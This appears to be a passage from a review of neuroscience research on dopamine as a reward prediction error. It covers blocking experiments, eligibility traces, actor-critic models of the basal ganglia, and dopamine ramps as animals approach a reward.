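Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, asked whether stimulation prevents blocking by acting as extra reward or as a prediction error. They first replicated, in 15 rats, the earlier finding that stimulation at the time of the expected food allows rats to learn about the added cue. This finding fits both accounts, since extra reward would also be surprising.

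In a second experiment, one group of rats received stimulation with the food throughout training, both when the first cue appeared alone and after the second cue was added. If stimulation is a reward, the first cue should come to predict food plus stimulation, leaving nothing new for the second cue to predict. If stimulation is an error, it should keep driving learning, so the rats should learn about the second cue too. They did, spending about as much time at the food port during the second cue as during a control cue that blocking couldn't affect (the difference was less than half a percentage point). Blocking occurred in the three comparison groups: rats without the light-sensitive protein, rats stimulated between trials, and rats stimulated with food after the control cue.

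The experiment depends on an assumption about how stimulation combines with the natural error. Suppose the light adds an amount s, so the total error is r + s − V. Learning would stop when V reached r + s, as it would with a larger reward, so the two accounts would predict the same result. Their predictions differ only if the animal's prediction cannot cancel the dopamine the light produces. Campbell and colleagues' experiment, described above, suggests that it mostly cannot, at least in the lateral accumbens, where expected stimulation released almost as much dopamine as unexpected stimulation.

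Usypchuk and colleagues also found that stimulation paired with the control cue's food did not increase responding to that cue, and took this as further evidence that stimulation doesn't make food more rewarding. This evidence is weaker, because an added prediction error should also have increased responding to the cue. There may have been no increase because the rats were already responding near their maximum. Even so, the main result is hard to explain if stimulation is simply a reward. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, endorse the conclusion that dopamine drives learning by producing a prediction error and not just by changing how valuable the reward seems.

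Researchers also disagree about what animals learn from the error. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which cues that preceded dopamine stimulation did not gain value of their own. Instead, rats learned to associate the cues with the events that followed, including events that had no value. These results support a causal role for dopamine in learning but count against the idea that the signal simply adds value to whatever came before it.

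### Learning without dopamine

If all reward learning depended on dopamine, animals without it would learn nothing about rewards. Mice genetically unable to make dopamine can be used to test this, but they barely move or eat without treatment, so they could perform badly on a task even if they had learned it.

*Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards* reports experiments that separated the two. Robinson and colleagues gave dopamine-deficient mice caffeine, which makes them active without involving dopamine, and let them explore a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. According to *Dopamine in the Brain*, the mice showed little sign of learning at the time. When the drug L-dopa later restored their dopamine, their behaviour showed that they had already learned where the food was. Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter found in *Morphine reward in dopamine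 deficient mice* that such mice, when given caffeine, also learned to prefer a place where they had received morphine.

The result was different when mice had to learn which lever to press. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, dopamine-deficient mice didn't learn to prefer a lever that produced food, even with caffeine. They did learn once the experimenters restored dopamine to the dorsal striatum. Perhaps mice need dopamine to learn which action produces food, but not to learn where food is. However, the caffeine-treated mice were also slow to collect their food after pressing, and this delay could itself have weakened learning.

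Partial losses of dopamine signalling may only slow learning. Mice in *Adaptor protein-3 produces synaptic vesicles that release phasic dopamine* lacked a protein that helps dopamine neurons release dopamine during rapid firing. They learned two T-maze tasks substantially later than normal mice. They also had less dopamine in the striatum overall, which could have caused the delay. However, other mice with a similar shortage but normal release during rapid firing did not show the same delay. This suggests that the impaired release during rapid firing was the cause.

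Receptor blockers also make it hard to separate learning from performance, so experimenters train animals on the drug and test them later without it. Flagel and colleagues (2011) did this with flupentixol, which blocks several types of dopamine receptor. Some rats tend to approach a lever that signals food, while others go to where the food will arrive. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* describes how the drug suppressed both responses during seven training sessions. In the drug-free test, the rats that tend to approach the lever behaved like untrained animals, but those that go to the food site had apparently learned despite the drug.

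*Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (Roughley and Killcross, 2019) found a possible problem with this second result. Roughley and Killcross trained rats with either a lever or a click, gave flupentixol before each of seven sessions, and then ran five sessions without it. Treated rats trained with the click seemed to have learned normally when the analysis counted only visits to the food port during the click. But the drug had also reduced visits at other times. After Roughley and Killcross subtracted this baseline, the treated rats showed a clear deficit at the start of the drug-free sessions.

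Nearly all their rats were the kind that approach levers, so the finding doesn't directly overturn the earlier one, but it weakens the evidence that rats don't need dopamine to learn to go to the food port. A selective blocker of D1 receptors impaired learning with both signals, while a D2 blocker impaired it only with the lever.

### Dopamine as a learning rate

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, proposed that natural dopamine bursts control how much an animal learns from an error but do not signal the error itself. They trained head-fixed mice with a tone followed, after a one-second delay, by sweetened water. In their model, mice learn a policy, a tendency to act in a certain way, directly from their performance instead of first learning the value of the tone. The error is the difference between how quickly the mouse collects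 the water and how quickly it expected to, and dopamine sets how much that error changes the policy.

An early observation fit poorly with the idea that a larger dopamine response means a larger error and therefore more learning. Across nine mice, those with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials ended up preparing for it least (correlation −0.85).

When a trained mouse licks before the water arrives, it is already performing well, so chance variation more often makes it slower than expected. On trials without early licking, it has more room to do better than expected. In their main experiment, Coddington and colleagues used this difference by adding brief stimulation at the reward, which roughly doubled the natural dopamine response. Five mice received it only after early licking, and six only when they had not licked early.

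If dopamine signals an error or reinforces recent actions, stimulation after early licking should increase that licking. If dopamine sets the learning rate, stimulation should strengthen the effect of the errors on those trials, which are mostly negative, and so reduce licking. Licking fell in the group stimulated after early licking and rose in the group stimulated on the other trials.

When Coddington and colleagues repeated the experiment with stronger and longer stimulation after early licking, licking increased instead, so strong stimulation seemed to act as a positive prediction error. This is a serious problem for many of the blocking experiments. Usypchuk and colleagues, for example, stimulated for two seconds, about ten times as long as the natural dopamine burst after a reward.

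Chang and colleagues' inhibition result is harder to explain as a change in learning rate. If the animals expected six pellets and received six, the error was zero, and changing the learning rate should have had no effect. Yet inhibition reduced later responding. The learning-rate account could still be right if the animals' performance produced some other error at that moment, but a negative reward prediction error is the simpler explanation.

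Experiments with calibrated stimulation also disagree. Coddington and colleagues followed a flash of light with reward-sized stimulation for five daily sessions and detected no dopamine response to the flash. When the stimulation was more than five times as large as a reward response, the flash did evoke dopamine, but dopamine did not dip when they left the stimulation out. Campbell and colleagues, who trained their mice for weeks, found a small response to the cue and a dip when they left the stimulation out. The longer training may explain why they detected learning. They also stimulated axons in the lateral accumbens instead of cells in the VTA.

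### Dopamine and present behaviour

A more radical objection is that dopamine activity resembles a prediction error only because animals move differently when rewards surprise them. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) measured the small forces that head-fixed mice exerted while waiting for reward. Some VTA dopamine neurons fired when the mice pushed forward and others when they pushed backward, whether or not the mice had learned the task. Force and licking explained how firing changed with reward size, probability and omission, which researchers usually attribute to prediction error. Activating or inhibiting the neurons immediately changed how the mice moved but did not affect learning.

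These findings challenge the first premise more than the others. Even if movement explains the firing in this task, the dopamine could still cause learning. Stimulation during training changes how rats respond to the cue later, when there is no stimulation, and this would be hard to explain if dopamine affected only movement at the time of its release.

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) argues that natural changes in dopamine mainly drive learning and have only a small effect on movement within the next second. Much of its evidence comes from stimulation matched to natural reward responses. Coddington and Dudman (2018) found that matched stimulation made mice prefer the place where they received it, but did not make them move. Movement required stimulation of the substantia nigra about five times as strong as a reward response. Long and colleagues (2024) likewise found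 that activating dopamine neurons had a strong effect on firing in the striatum within a second only when dopamine release exceeded about three to four times the response to a reward.

Lee and colleagues (2020) compared dopamine's roles in learning and in starting movement by inhibiting dopamine neurons in the same mice either before or just after a reward. Inhibiting them after the reward greatly reduced the mice's learned anticipatory licking. Inhibiting them before the reward, as the mice started to lick, had a modest effect on licking when the neurons were in the substantia nigra and no significant effect when they were in the VTA. Inhibiting a motor area of the cortex produced the reverse pattern, which showed that the method could detect an immediate effect on licking.

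Dopamine released during movement might also cause learning. Markowitz and colleagues (2023) found that when mice moved spontaneously in an open arena, dopamine signals in the dorsolateral striatum were about as large as those to surprising rewards. They then stimulated dopamine axons at a natural level whenever a mouse made a movement they had selected. The mouse made that movement more often, even after the stimulation ended.

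The main weakness of the learning primacy hypothesis is that overstimulation can't explain why several experiments have found that silencing dopamine neurons changes the chance that an animal will start or choose a movement. A minority of dopamine neurons might also specialise in movement, and experiments that manipulate a whole group together could hide their contribution. Reward responses may also be too low a standard for judging which dopamine levels are natural, since drugs or highly aversive events might cause larger changes.

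In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) conclude from existing data and computer models that a dopamine prediction error both updates value and directly affects the conditioned response. Coddington and colleagues found no immediate effect on licking when they stimulated VTA dopamine neurons at a trained cue. Mice licked 2.3 times a second with or without the stimulation. If Hennig and colleagues are right, licking during a cue is an imperfect measure of what a mouse has learned, because dopamine released during the cue also affects licking directly.

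## How dopamine changes the basal ganglia

When a rat presses a lever and food arrives a second later, the prediction error comes after the neurons that drove the press have stopped firing. To learn from the error, the brain has to change the synapses (connections between neurons) that helped cause the press, not the many others active before or since. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. Dopamine alone cannot single out the right synapses, because each burst reaches many of them at once.

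### Eligibility traces and the three-factor rule

The usual solution is an eligibility trace, a short-lived mark on recently active synapses that lets a later signal change them. Two things must happen together to leave the mark: the sending neuron releases its transmitter, and the receiving neuron becomes active. Dopamine is the third factor:

change in strength = learning rate × eligibility trace × dopamine signal

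The dopamine signal is the departure from the resting level, so it is positive during a burst and negative during a pause.

For example, a light comes on and a neuron in the cortex fires, releasing glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, onto a D1 neuron in the striatum. The D1 neuron fires a few milliseconds later, and the trace at the synapse between them jumps to 1, but the synapse is not yet stronger. The trace then fades to 37 percent of its size with each second. If a dopamine burst of size 1 arrives after one second and the learning rate is 0.1, the synapse gains 0.1 × 0.37 × 1, or 0.037. A burst after two seconds would add 0.014, and a burst after four seconds less than 0.002. A neighbouring synapse whose cortical neuron stayed silent has a trace of 0, so the same dopamine leaves it unchanged.

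Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, explain why an eligibility trace should last about as long as an action. If a baby reaches for a bottle three times, taking about a second each time, and grasps it only on the third attempt, a trace much shorter than a second would fade before the baby got the milk. A much longer trace would strengthen the two failed attempts nearly as much as the successful one. Theorists therefore expected traces of roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds for learning simple actions, though they had little evidence from synapses at the time.

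### Measuring the rule at synapses

Early evidence that dopamine affects these synapses came from Reynolds, Hyland and Wickens (2001), who let rats press a lever to stimulate their own substantia nigra, then recorded from striatal neurons in the same rats. *Neural mechanisms of reward-related motor learning* (Wickens, Reynolds and Hyland, 2003) reports that similar stimulation strengthened the inputs from the cortex, and that the strengthening was greatest in the rats that had learned fastest to press the lever. A drug that blocks D1 receptors prevented the strengthening. The link with learning speed is only a correlation, and electrical stimulation also excites neurons that do not release dopamine.

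Shen and colleagues (2008) studied the two kinds of striatal neuron, D1 and D2, separately. They found that synapses on both kinds could strengthen or weaken depending on dopamine, and that the loss of dopamine disrupted this. Together with later work, their results suggest that recently active synapses strengthen on D1 neurons when dopamine rises and on D2 neurons when it falls.

Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, measured the timing of dopamine's effect on dendritic spines in the nucleus accumbens. These spines are tiny knobs that receive most of a striatal neuron's excitatory input and swell as their synapses strengthen. In brain slices, the researchers used light to release glutamate onto a single spine, then made the D1 neuron fire three spikes. They repeated this pairing ten times in one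 second and stimulated the dopamine axons at various delays. They ran the sequence 15 times.

The spines grew only if dopamine arrived about 0.3 to 2 seconds after the pairing began. Pairing had no effect without dopamine, or when dopamine came one second before the pairing or five seconds after it began. Gerstner and colleagues point out that the pairing itself lasted a second, so the trace outlived the activity by only about a second. The 150 pairings were also far more than a single action is likely to produce.

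Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, propose a chemical basis for the trace. Calcium enters the spine during the pairing and slowly primes an enzyme, AC1. Dopamine acting on D1 receptors can then switch on the primed enzyme, which starts the reactions that enlarge the spine. If dopamine comes first, its effect has faded by the time the enzyme is ready. The earlier experiments support this proposal, since blocking AC1 stopped one of these reactions. The model also reproduces the time window, but this is weaker support because Urakubo and colleagues built the enzyme's delays of about 0.3 and 2 seconds into the model.

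The same laboratory later found the opposite rule at D2 neurons. In slices of the accumbens, a dip in dopamine as short as 0.4 seconds allowed spines on D2 neurons to grow, provided that adenosine receptors were active. In a related experiment, mice learned that one tone predicted a reward, but at first they also licked in response to other tones. When the other tones repeatedly came without reward, dopamine dipped and the mice learned to tell the tones apart. Interfering with the chemical signals needed for spine growth impaired this discrimination.

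Extinction of the response to the rewarded tone did not seem to involve dopamine dips or D2 neurons. This is a problem for the simplest account, because omitting a reward should produce a negative prediction error in extinction too.

### Learning over longer delays

Animals can learn about rewards that come much more than two seconds after an action. Temporal-difference learning can handle these delays with short traces because the error moves back from the reward one step at a time. Each dopamine burst then only has to change the synapses that were active just before it.

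This requires some neural activity at every step. If nothing happens during the delay, the brain would have to supply this activity itself, perhaps through neurons that fire at different times during the wait. Neurons that represent the action might also keep firing until the reward comes, repeatedly renewing the trace.

Traces can last longer outside the striatum. Gerstner and colleagues review experiments on slices of cortex in which noradrenaline strengthened synapses when it came up to 5 seconds after the pairing, but not when it came 10 seconds after. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, dopamine had this effect even a minute later. Such long traces could link distant events, but would also give credit to much of what happened in between.

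### From the striatum to movement

The two kinds of striatal neuron begin two pathways to the output nuclei of the basal ganglia. These nuclei constantly inhibit the thalamus and so limit how strongly it excites the motor cortex. In the direct pathway, D1 neurons inhibit the output nuclei, which releases the thalamus from inhibition and favours movement.

The indirect pathway has more steps, passing through the external globus pallidus and the subthalamic nucleus (*Synaptic mechanisms modulate the spatiotemporal dynamics of striatal direct pathway neurons*, 2026). D2 neurons inhibit the external globus pallidus, which then inhibits the subthalamic nucleus less. As a result, the subthalamic nucleus excites the output nuclei more strongly, and these inhibit the thalamus more, which suppresses movement.

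On this classical account, the D1 neurons for an action promote it ("go") and the D2 neurons suppress it ("no-go"). The opposite learning rules then seem to make sense, because better-than-expected outcomes strengthen "go" and worse-than-expected outcomes strengthen "no-go".

### Actor and critic

A learner that chooses actions needs to store more than the value of each situation. In an actor-critic model, the critic predicts value and the actor holds a preference for each action. The same temporal-difference error trains both:

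critic: new V(now) = old V(now) + critic's learning rate × error

actor: new preference for the chosen action = old preference + actor's learning rate × error

The actor chooses an action more often when its preference is higher compared with the others. The critic makes learning depend on how much reward is expected. If an action earns a reward of 1 and the trial ends, the error is +1 in a situation with a value of 0, so the action becomes more likely, but the error is −1 in a situation with a value of 2, so the action becomes less likely.

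Houk, Adams and Barto (1995) proposed that the basal ganglia work in this way, with the critic in striosomes, small patches scattered through the striatum, and the actor in the surrounding tissue. A later and more common proposal is that the critic is in the ventral striatum and the actor is in the dorsal striatum. O'Doherty and colleagues (2004) tested this division with functional MRI while people either chose between pictures to get juice or had no control over the choice. Activity in the ventral striatum followed prediction errors in both conditions, but activity in the dorsal striatum followed them mainly when people made the choice.

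This fits the proposed division between critic and actor, although activity that follows the error cannot show what each region learns from it. The value-like signal in D1 neurons of the lateral accumbens provides some support for a critic there. Dopamine-deficient mice could learn which lever to press only with dopamine in the dorsal striatum, which is some evidence for an actor there.

But the ventral striatum also influences action. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* describes an experiment in which blocking dopamine receptors in rats' nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, reduced both the responses of neurons there to a reward cue and the lever pressing that followed the cue.

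### Weighing benefits against costs

Collins and Frank (2014) gave the actor two weights for each action instead of a single preference. In their opponent actor model, G ("go") represents the action's benefits and N ("no-go") its costs:

new G = old G + learning rate × old G × error

new N = old N − learning rate × old N × error

tendency to act = (b × G) − (c × N)

A positive error raises G and lowers N, and a negative error does the reverse. Each change is also proportional to the weight itself, so larger weights change faster. High dopamine at the moment of choice makes the multiplier b larger than the multiplier c, and low dopamine makes c larger than b.

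As an example, suppose both weights start at 1 and the learning rate is 0.4. Each good outcome produces an error of +0.5 and each bad outcome an error of −0.5, though in the full model the errors would shrink as the critic learned. After one good outcome, G is 1.2 and N is 0.8. If a bad outcome follows, both become 0.96. The table gives the tendency to act when b and c are both 1, when high dopamine makes them 1.5 and 0.5, and when low dopamine makes them 0.5 and 1.5.

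| Past outcomes | G | N | Medium dopamine | High dopamine | Low dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good, one bad | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| One good | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.40 | −0.60 |
| Two good | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| One bad | 0.80 | 1.20 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −1.40 |
| Two bad | 0.64 | 1.44 | −0.80 | 0.24 | −1.84 |

After one good and one bad outcome, the animal tends to act if dopamine is high and hold back if it is low, even though its stored weights are the same. Dopamine also affects how well the animal distinguishes between options. The gap between the two good options is 0.44 with high dopamine and 0.36 with low dopamine, and these values are reversed for the two bad options. A drug given after learning could therefore change an animal's choices without changing what it has learned, and researchers have tested similar predictions in people with Parkinson's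 disease.

The model works only if dopamine changes the balance between D1 and D2 neurons quickly enough to affect a choice. Dopamine changes of natural size have only weak effects on striatal firing within a second, so a brief burst may do little. A slower change in dopamine is a more plausible way to shift the balance. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* cites Lahiri and Bevan (2020), who found in brain slices that natural-sized dopamine release made D1 neurons fire more readily for at least ten minutes. But a single brief pulse of light, used to trigger the release, was enough to produce the full effect. Dopamine pulses arrive often in a living animal, so the effect might always be present and vary little from one choice to the next.

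### Testing "go" and "no-go"

Stimulation experiments support the classical account. Kravitz and colleagues (2010) used light to activate D1 or D2 neurons in the dorsal striatum of mice. Activating D1 neurons increased movement, while activating D2 neurons made the mice freeze and move slowly, like animals with Parkinson's disease. In 2012 they let mice trigger the stimulation themselves by touching a sensor. Mice returned to the sensor that activated D1 neurons and briefly avoided the one that activated D2 neurons.

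Recordings are harder to reconcile with a simple version of the account, in which D1 neurons are active during movement and D2 neurons during rest. Cui and colleagues (2013) found that both types became more active when mice began to move. *Erasing "bad memories"* (2025) notes that recordings also link D2 neurons to starting movements and changing movement sequences, even though manipulating these neurons directly shows that they inhibit movement.

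D1 and D2 neurons can be active together even if they have opposite effects on movement. To turn left, a mouse might activate the D1 neurons that promote turning left and the D2 neurons that suppress turning right. But Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025) show in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* that this arrangement makes it difficult to learn from bad outcomes. Suppose the mouse turns left and the outcome is bad. Dopamine falls, which strengthens recently active synapses on D2 neurons. These are the neurons that suppress turning right, so the mouse becomes more likely to turn left again. Synapses on the D1 neurons that promote turning left may weaken, but often not enough to offset this effect. In simulations, a model with this arrangement learned from rewards for correct choices but failed when the only feedback was punishment for mistakes.

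Lindsey and colleagues suggest that once the animal has chosen an action, the striatum receives a copy of that choice, known as an efference copy. The copy excites both the D1 and the D2 neurons for the chosen action. If D and I are the activity of these D1 and D2 neurons, the tendency to choose the action depends on D − I. In the simplest version of the learning rules, the change in D is proportional to error × D, and the change in I to −error × I. Subtracting one from the other gives:

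change in (D − I) ∝ error × (D + I)

Learning therefore depends on the sum of D and I, and choice on their difference. Suppose D is 3 and I is 2, and the copy adds 5 to each. The difference is still 1, so the copy does not change the choice, but the sum rises from 5 to 15. With the copy added, a bad outcome weakens the tendency to repeat the chosen action, as it should.

The copy would also let the striatum learn from actions that other brain regions choose. If the motor cortex makes the mouse turn right while the striatum favours turning left, the copy marks turning right as the action to learn about. Machine-learning researchers call this off-policy learning, because the learner improves its own choices using the results of choices it did not make.

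The error has to change too. An ordinary critic values a situation according to how the whole animal behaves there, which may be better than the striatum would manage alone. Lindsey and colleagues therefore replace the old value of the situation with Q, the reward expected from taking a particular action in it:

error = r + V(now) − Q(previous situation, previous action)

Here V(now) is the value of the best available action. In one simulation, another pathway guided the animal towards correct actions and the striatum had little control over behaviour. The striatum learned well from this error but not from the ordinary temporal-difference error.

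Lindsey and colleagues compared these ideas with recordings from mice moving freely without a task. Just before a movement, the D1 neurons linked to it were slightly more active than usual, and the linked D2 neurons were slightly less active. Both groups then became more active during the movement. This pattern matches the model and also appeared in the four mice in which both cell types were recorded at once. Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum also fitted the action-dependent error better than the alternatives. However, the mice received no rewards or punishments, so these results support the predicted activity more than the claim that the copy corrects learning. A stronger test would be to remove the copy and check whether mice stop learning from mistakes.

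### Changes in behaving animals

Brain slices allow precise control of timing but cannot show which synapses change when an animal learns. Oettl and colleagues (2020) found that pairing an odour with light-driven dopamine release strengthened the ventral striatum's response to that odour, much as pairing it with a reward would. Campbell and colleagues saw a change in D1 but not D2 neurons, which is what opposite rules for the two types would produce if learning depends on dopamine bursts.

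The role of D2 neurons is less clear. Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, recorded from mice as they learned within a single session which cues led to reward. The better a mouse distinguished the cues, the better its D1 neurons did. D2 neurons changed only modestly and not in step with behaviour. This seems at odds with the tone experiment, in which telling rewarded and unrewarded tones apart depended on signals for spine growth in the accumbens. Changes at a small share of D2 synapses might affect discrimination without altering average firing much. The mice in the tone experiment also already licked to unrewarded tones at the start, which may have produced larger dopamine dips.

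Changes in firing can result from learning elsewhere in the brain, so they are only indirect evidence about striatal synapses. Piette, Hubert and colleagues (2026), in *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*, measured the connection from the cortex to the dorsolateral striatum more directly. They used light to activate cortical axons there and recorded the electrical response before and after a mouse's first encounter with a piece of sticky tape. After one contact, most mice later avoided the tape, and some groups still avoided it a month later.

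A day after the contact, the average response had grown in the 23 mice that had touched sticky tape, but not in mice that had encountered non-sticky tape or no tape. It grew in 11 of the 23, 10 of which had freed themselves within 20 seconds. Of the 12 mice without an increase, 9 had taken longer. Blocking receptors for endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like molecules, prevented the mice from learning from a single contact.

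This chemical pathway differs from the one Yagishita and colleagues traced in the accumbens, and it needs only a few spikes instead of repeated pairings. Some mice with longer contacts learned to avoid the tape without any measured strengthening, so they probably relied on another mechanism or part of the brain.

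## Value, vigour and the cost of time

When a cue unexpectedly signals food, the reward prediction error is positive and the value of the animal's situation also jumps, so the dopamine response to a sudden cue could reflect either. Recording dopamine during a slow approach to a familiar reward can show which of the two it follows.

Suppose an animal runs down a corridor with four positions, A to D, and receives a reward of 1 as it leaves D. Once it has learned the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.8 per step, the values of the positions are 0.51, 0.64, 0.80 and 1, rising as the reward gets nearer. The reward prediction error is 0 at every step. From B to C, for example, it is 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.64 = 0. The average rate of reward over the last several minutes hardly changes during a single run. Dopamine should therefore stay level during a run if it carries the error, but rise all the way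 to the reward if it carries value.

### Dopamine that rises towards an expected reward

In *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards*, Howe, Tierney and colleagues (2013) used voltammetry to follow dopamine in the striatum of rats running mazes. Dopamine usually rose gradually until the rat reached the reward, but occasionally fell instead. The size of these ramps depended on how far away and how large the reward was, and the ramps persisted long after the rats had mastered the maze.

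Researchers had already seen shorter rises. *Tamping Ramping* describes an experiment by Roitman and colleagues in which a rat could press a lever for sugar at any time after a cue. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens began to rise shortly before the press and peaked around it. Dopamine rose this way even when the rat waited more than five seconds, so the rise wasn't just a late part of the response to the cue.

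Arif Hamid, Joshua Berke and colleagues (2016) argued that the rising signal is value. In a nose-poke task much like the one Mohebi and colleagues later used, they found that dopamine matched an estimate of discounted future reward from second to second. Artificially changing dopamine immediately altered the rats' willingness to start work and reinforced the choice they had just made. Hamid and colleagues concluded that dopamine carries a single quantity, the reward available in return for effort, which the brain uses for both motivation and learning. Mohebi and colleagues also linked the slow rise in dopamine release to motivation, and the bursts of firing to learning.

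Value makes sense as a motivational signal, because it is highest when a large reward is close and effort is most likely to succeed. But it would be a poor teaching signal. At position D it is still 1 after the animal has nothing left to learn, so every run would strengthen the same synapses again. If a rise in dopamine can either motivate effort or drive learning, the receiving neurons need some way to distinguish the two. Berke has suggested that they switch between a learning mode and a performance mode, perhaps under the control of cholinergic interneurons.

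### Moving mice along a virtual track

To compare the value and error explanations, HyungGoo Kim and colleagues (2020) had mice approach a reward along a virtual corridor. On some trials, the scene suddenly jumped forward.

Suppose a mouse is suddenly moved from A to C. Value jumps from 0.51 to 0.80 and then continues to climb, so a value signal should jump and remain high. The error is positive only at the jump, when it is 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.51, or 0.13, so an error signal should show a brief burst. A jump of the same length from B to D gives a larger error, 0.16, because discounted value rises more steeply near the reward.

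Dopamine rose in brief bursts on top of the ramp. The bursts were bigger after longer jumps and, among jumps of equal length, when the mouse landed closer to the reward. Startle could excite dopamine neurons after a jump, but it wouldn't explain why the landing position mattered. The ramp was also steeper when the scene moved faster, but this is weaker evidence because value would also climb faster.

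These results fit a signal that follows the rate of change of value. But they don't explain the ramp, because in a corridor the animal knows well, discounting should exactly cancel the steady increase in value.

### Why the error might not vanish

Samuel Gershman (2014) pointed out that the error may persist if the animal's representation of space forces its value estimates into the wrong shape. Suppose an animal can represent value only as some multiple of its squared closeness to the goal. The values of four successive positions might then be 1, 4, 9 and 16. Learning can scale this curve but can't change its shape. If discounting is slight, the error at each step is roughly the increase in value, which is 3, then 5, then 7, so it rises in a straight line.

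Mikhael and colleagues (2022) started from the animal's uncertainty about where it is. If a mouse is equally likely to be one step ahead of C or one step behind it, its estimate of C's value is the average of 1 and 0.64, which is 0.82. This is 2.5 percent above the true value of 0.8. The estimate at B is also 2.5 percent too high, so the overestimate is proportional to value.

On this account, the mouse is more certain about the position it has just left than the one it is entering, because it has had time to look at the walls at the old position. It therefore overestimates the value of the new position more than that of the old one, which produces a positive prediction error. Ordinary learning would remove this error by settling on the wrong values. Mikhael and colleagues proposed that the brain corrects for the bias when it updates value, so learning settles on accurate values while the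 error stays positive and grows with value.

They tested the idea by gradually darkening the virtual corridor as the mouse approached the reward, so that the mouse found it harder to judge its position. As the theory predicts, dopamine at first rose faster than usual and then fell below its usual course, making a bump instead of a ramp.

Forgetting could have a similar effect. In a model by Kato and Morita (2016), stored values decay over time, so positive prediction errors must keep restoring them. If every value decays by the same fraction, the highest values, which are those nearest the reward, lose the most and need the largest errors to restore them.

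### Learning from inferred values

Priestley and Akam (2026) offer a different explanation, based on two ways of estimating value. A cached value is one the animal has stored from past experience. An inferred value is one it works out on the spot from a model of the world, for example from how far away the food is and how much was there last time. One reward is enough to change inferred values along the whole route, while cached values change slowly, perhaps over hundreds of runs.

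If an animal has already worked out that a place is valuable, it can use that knowledge to speed up its slower learning. Priestley and Akam's rule for the error is:

error = r + γ × [k × inferred V(next) + (1 − k) × cached V(next)] − cached V(now)

The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the inferred value gets. The part before the minus sign is the target that the old estimate should move towards. It includes the inferred value because the target should be the best estimate available. The part after the minus sign is the prediction that needs correcting, and it contains only the cached value because only the cached value will change.

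The table applies the rule to the corridor, with k at 0.5 and inferred values already correct.

| Rule and stage of learning | A to B | B to C | C to D | At reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values only, all still 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inferred value in target, cached values still 0 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Inferred value in target, cached values half learned | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
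| Inferred value in target, cached values fully learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferred value in target and prediction, cached values still 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

When inferred value enters only the target, the error ramps up as the animal approaches the reward and updates the cached value of every position at once. In the last row, inferred value enters the prediction as well. The animal already expects what it will find, so the error is 0 before the reward even though all the cached values are wrong, and the error at the reward is half as large as with cached values alone. In Priestley and Akam's simulations, this version learned more slowly than ordinary temporal-difference learning, while the version with inferred value only in the target learned faster.

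The model also accounts for two findings that are hard to explain by slow learning alone. Krausz and colleagues (2023) let rats reach the same food sites by several routes. A reward at a site made the ramp larger on the next visit and an omitted reward made it smaller, even if the rat came by a different route. Guru and colleagues (2020) found that ramps appeared within the first few runs in a new place, shrank over long training, and returned when the experimenters moved the larger reward to the other end of the track. The animals became expert at the task well before the ramps shrank. This makes sense if inferred values can guide an animal while it is still learning the cached values.

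This model and the one based on uncertainty both reproduce the bump, so the darkened corridor doesn't distinguish between them. Priestley and Akam's main objection to the uncertainty model is based on the circuit that Campbell and colleagues described. In that circuit, the old value appears to be a delayed copy of the new one, so it should carry the same uncertainty, and the bias that the model depends on would not arise.

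Priestley and Akam's model assumes that the brain can infer value quickly without the striatum, and they fix k at 0.5 in their simulations for simplicity. They suggest that inferred value reaches the VTA directly from the frontal cortex. This is testable, because stimulating that path should only raise dopamine, without the later dip that follows stimulation of D1 neurons, and silencing it should abolish ramps.

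### The gap between trials

Ramps also depend on the timescale of the environment, which none of these models was built around. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) played mice an eight-second tone and gave them sugar water one second after it ended. In some sessions the pitch changed steadily, indicating how close the reward was, and in others it stayed the same. The gap between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds.

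Dopamine in the accumbens core ramped up only when the tone's pitch changed and the gap between trials was short. In one group, the ramp appeared on the first day of short gaps and disappeared on the first day of a fixed pitch. Within the short-gap sessions, ramps were weaker on trials that followed longer gaps. Mice licked about as much in anticipation with or without a ramp, so differences in behaviour or learning are unlikely to explain the ramps. The result was similar when mice ran along a virtual corridor, although the ramps took longer to appear and disappear.

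Floeder and colleagues had predicted this from a theory in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to its possible causes, and in which memory for recent events gets shorter when events are frequent. Error-based theories could perhaps explain the finding too, but only with the extra assumption that animals discount the future more steeply when rewards come close together, which would make value climb more sharply within each trial. A mouse can tell from the tone's changing pitch how near the reward is, however far apart the rewards are, so on Priestley and Akam's account inferred value should rise in both conditions.

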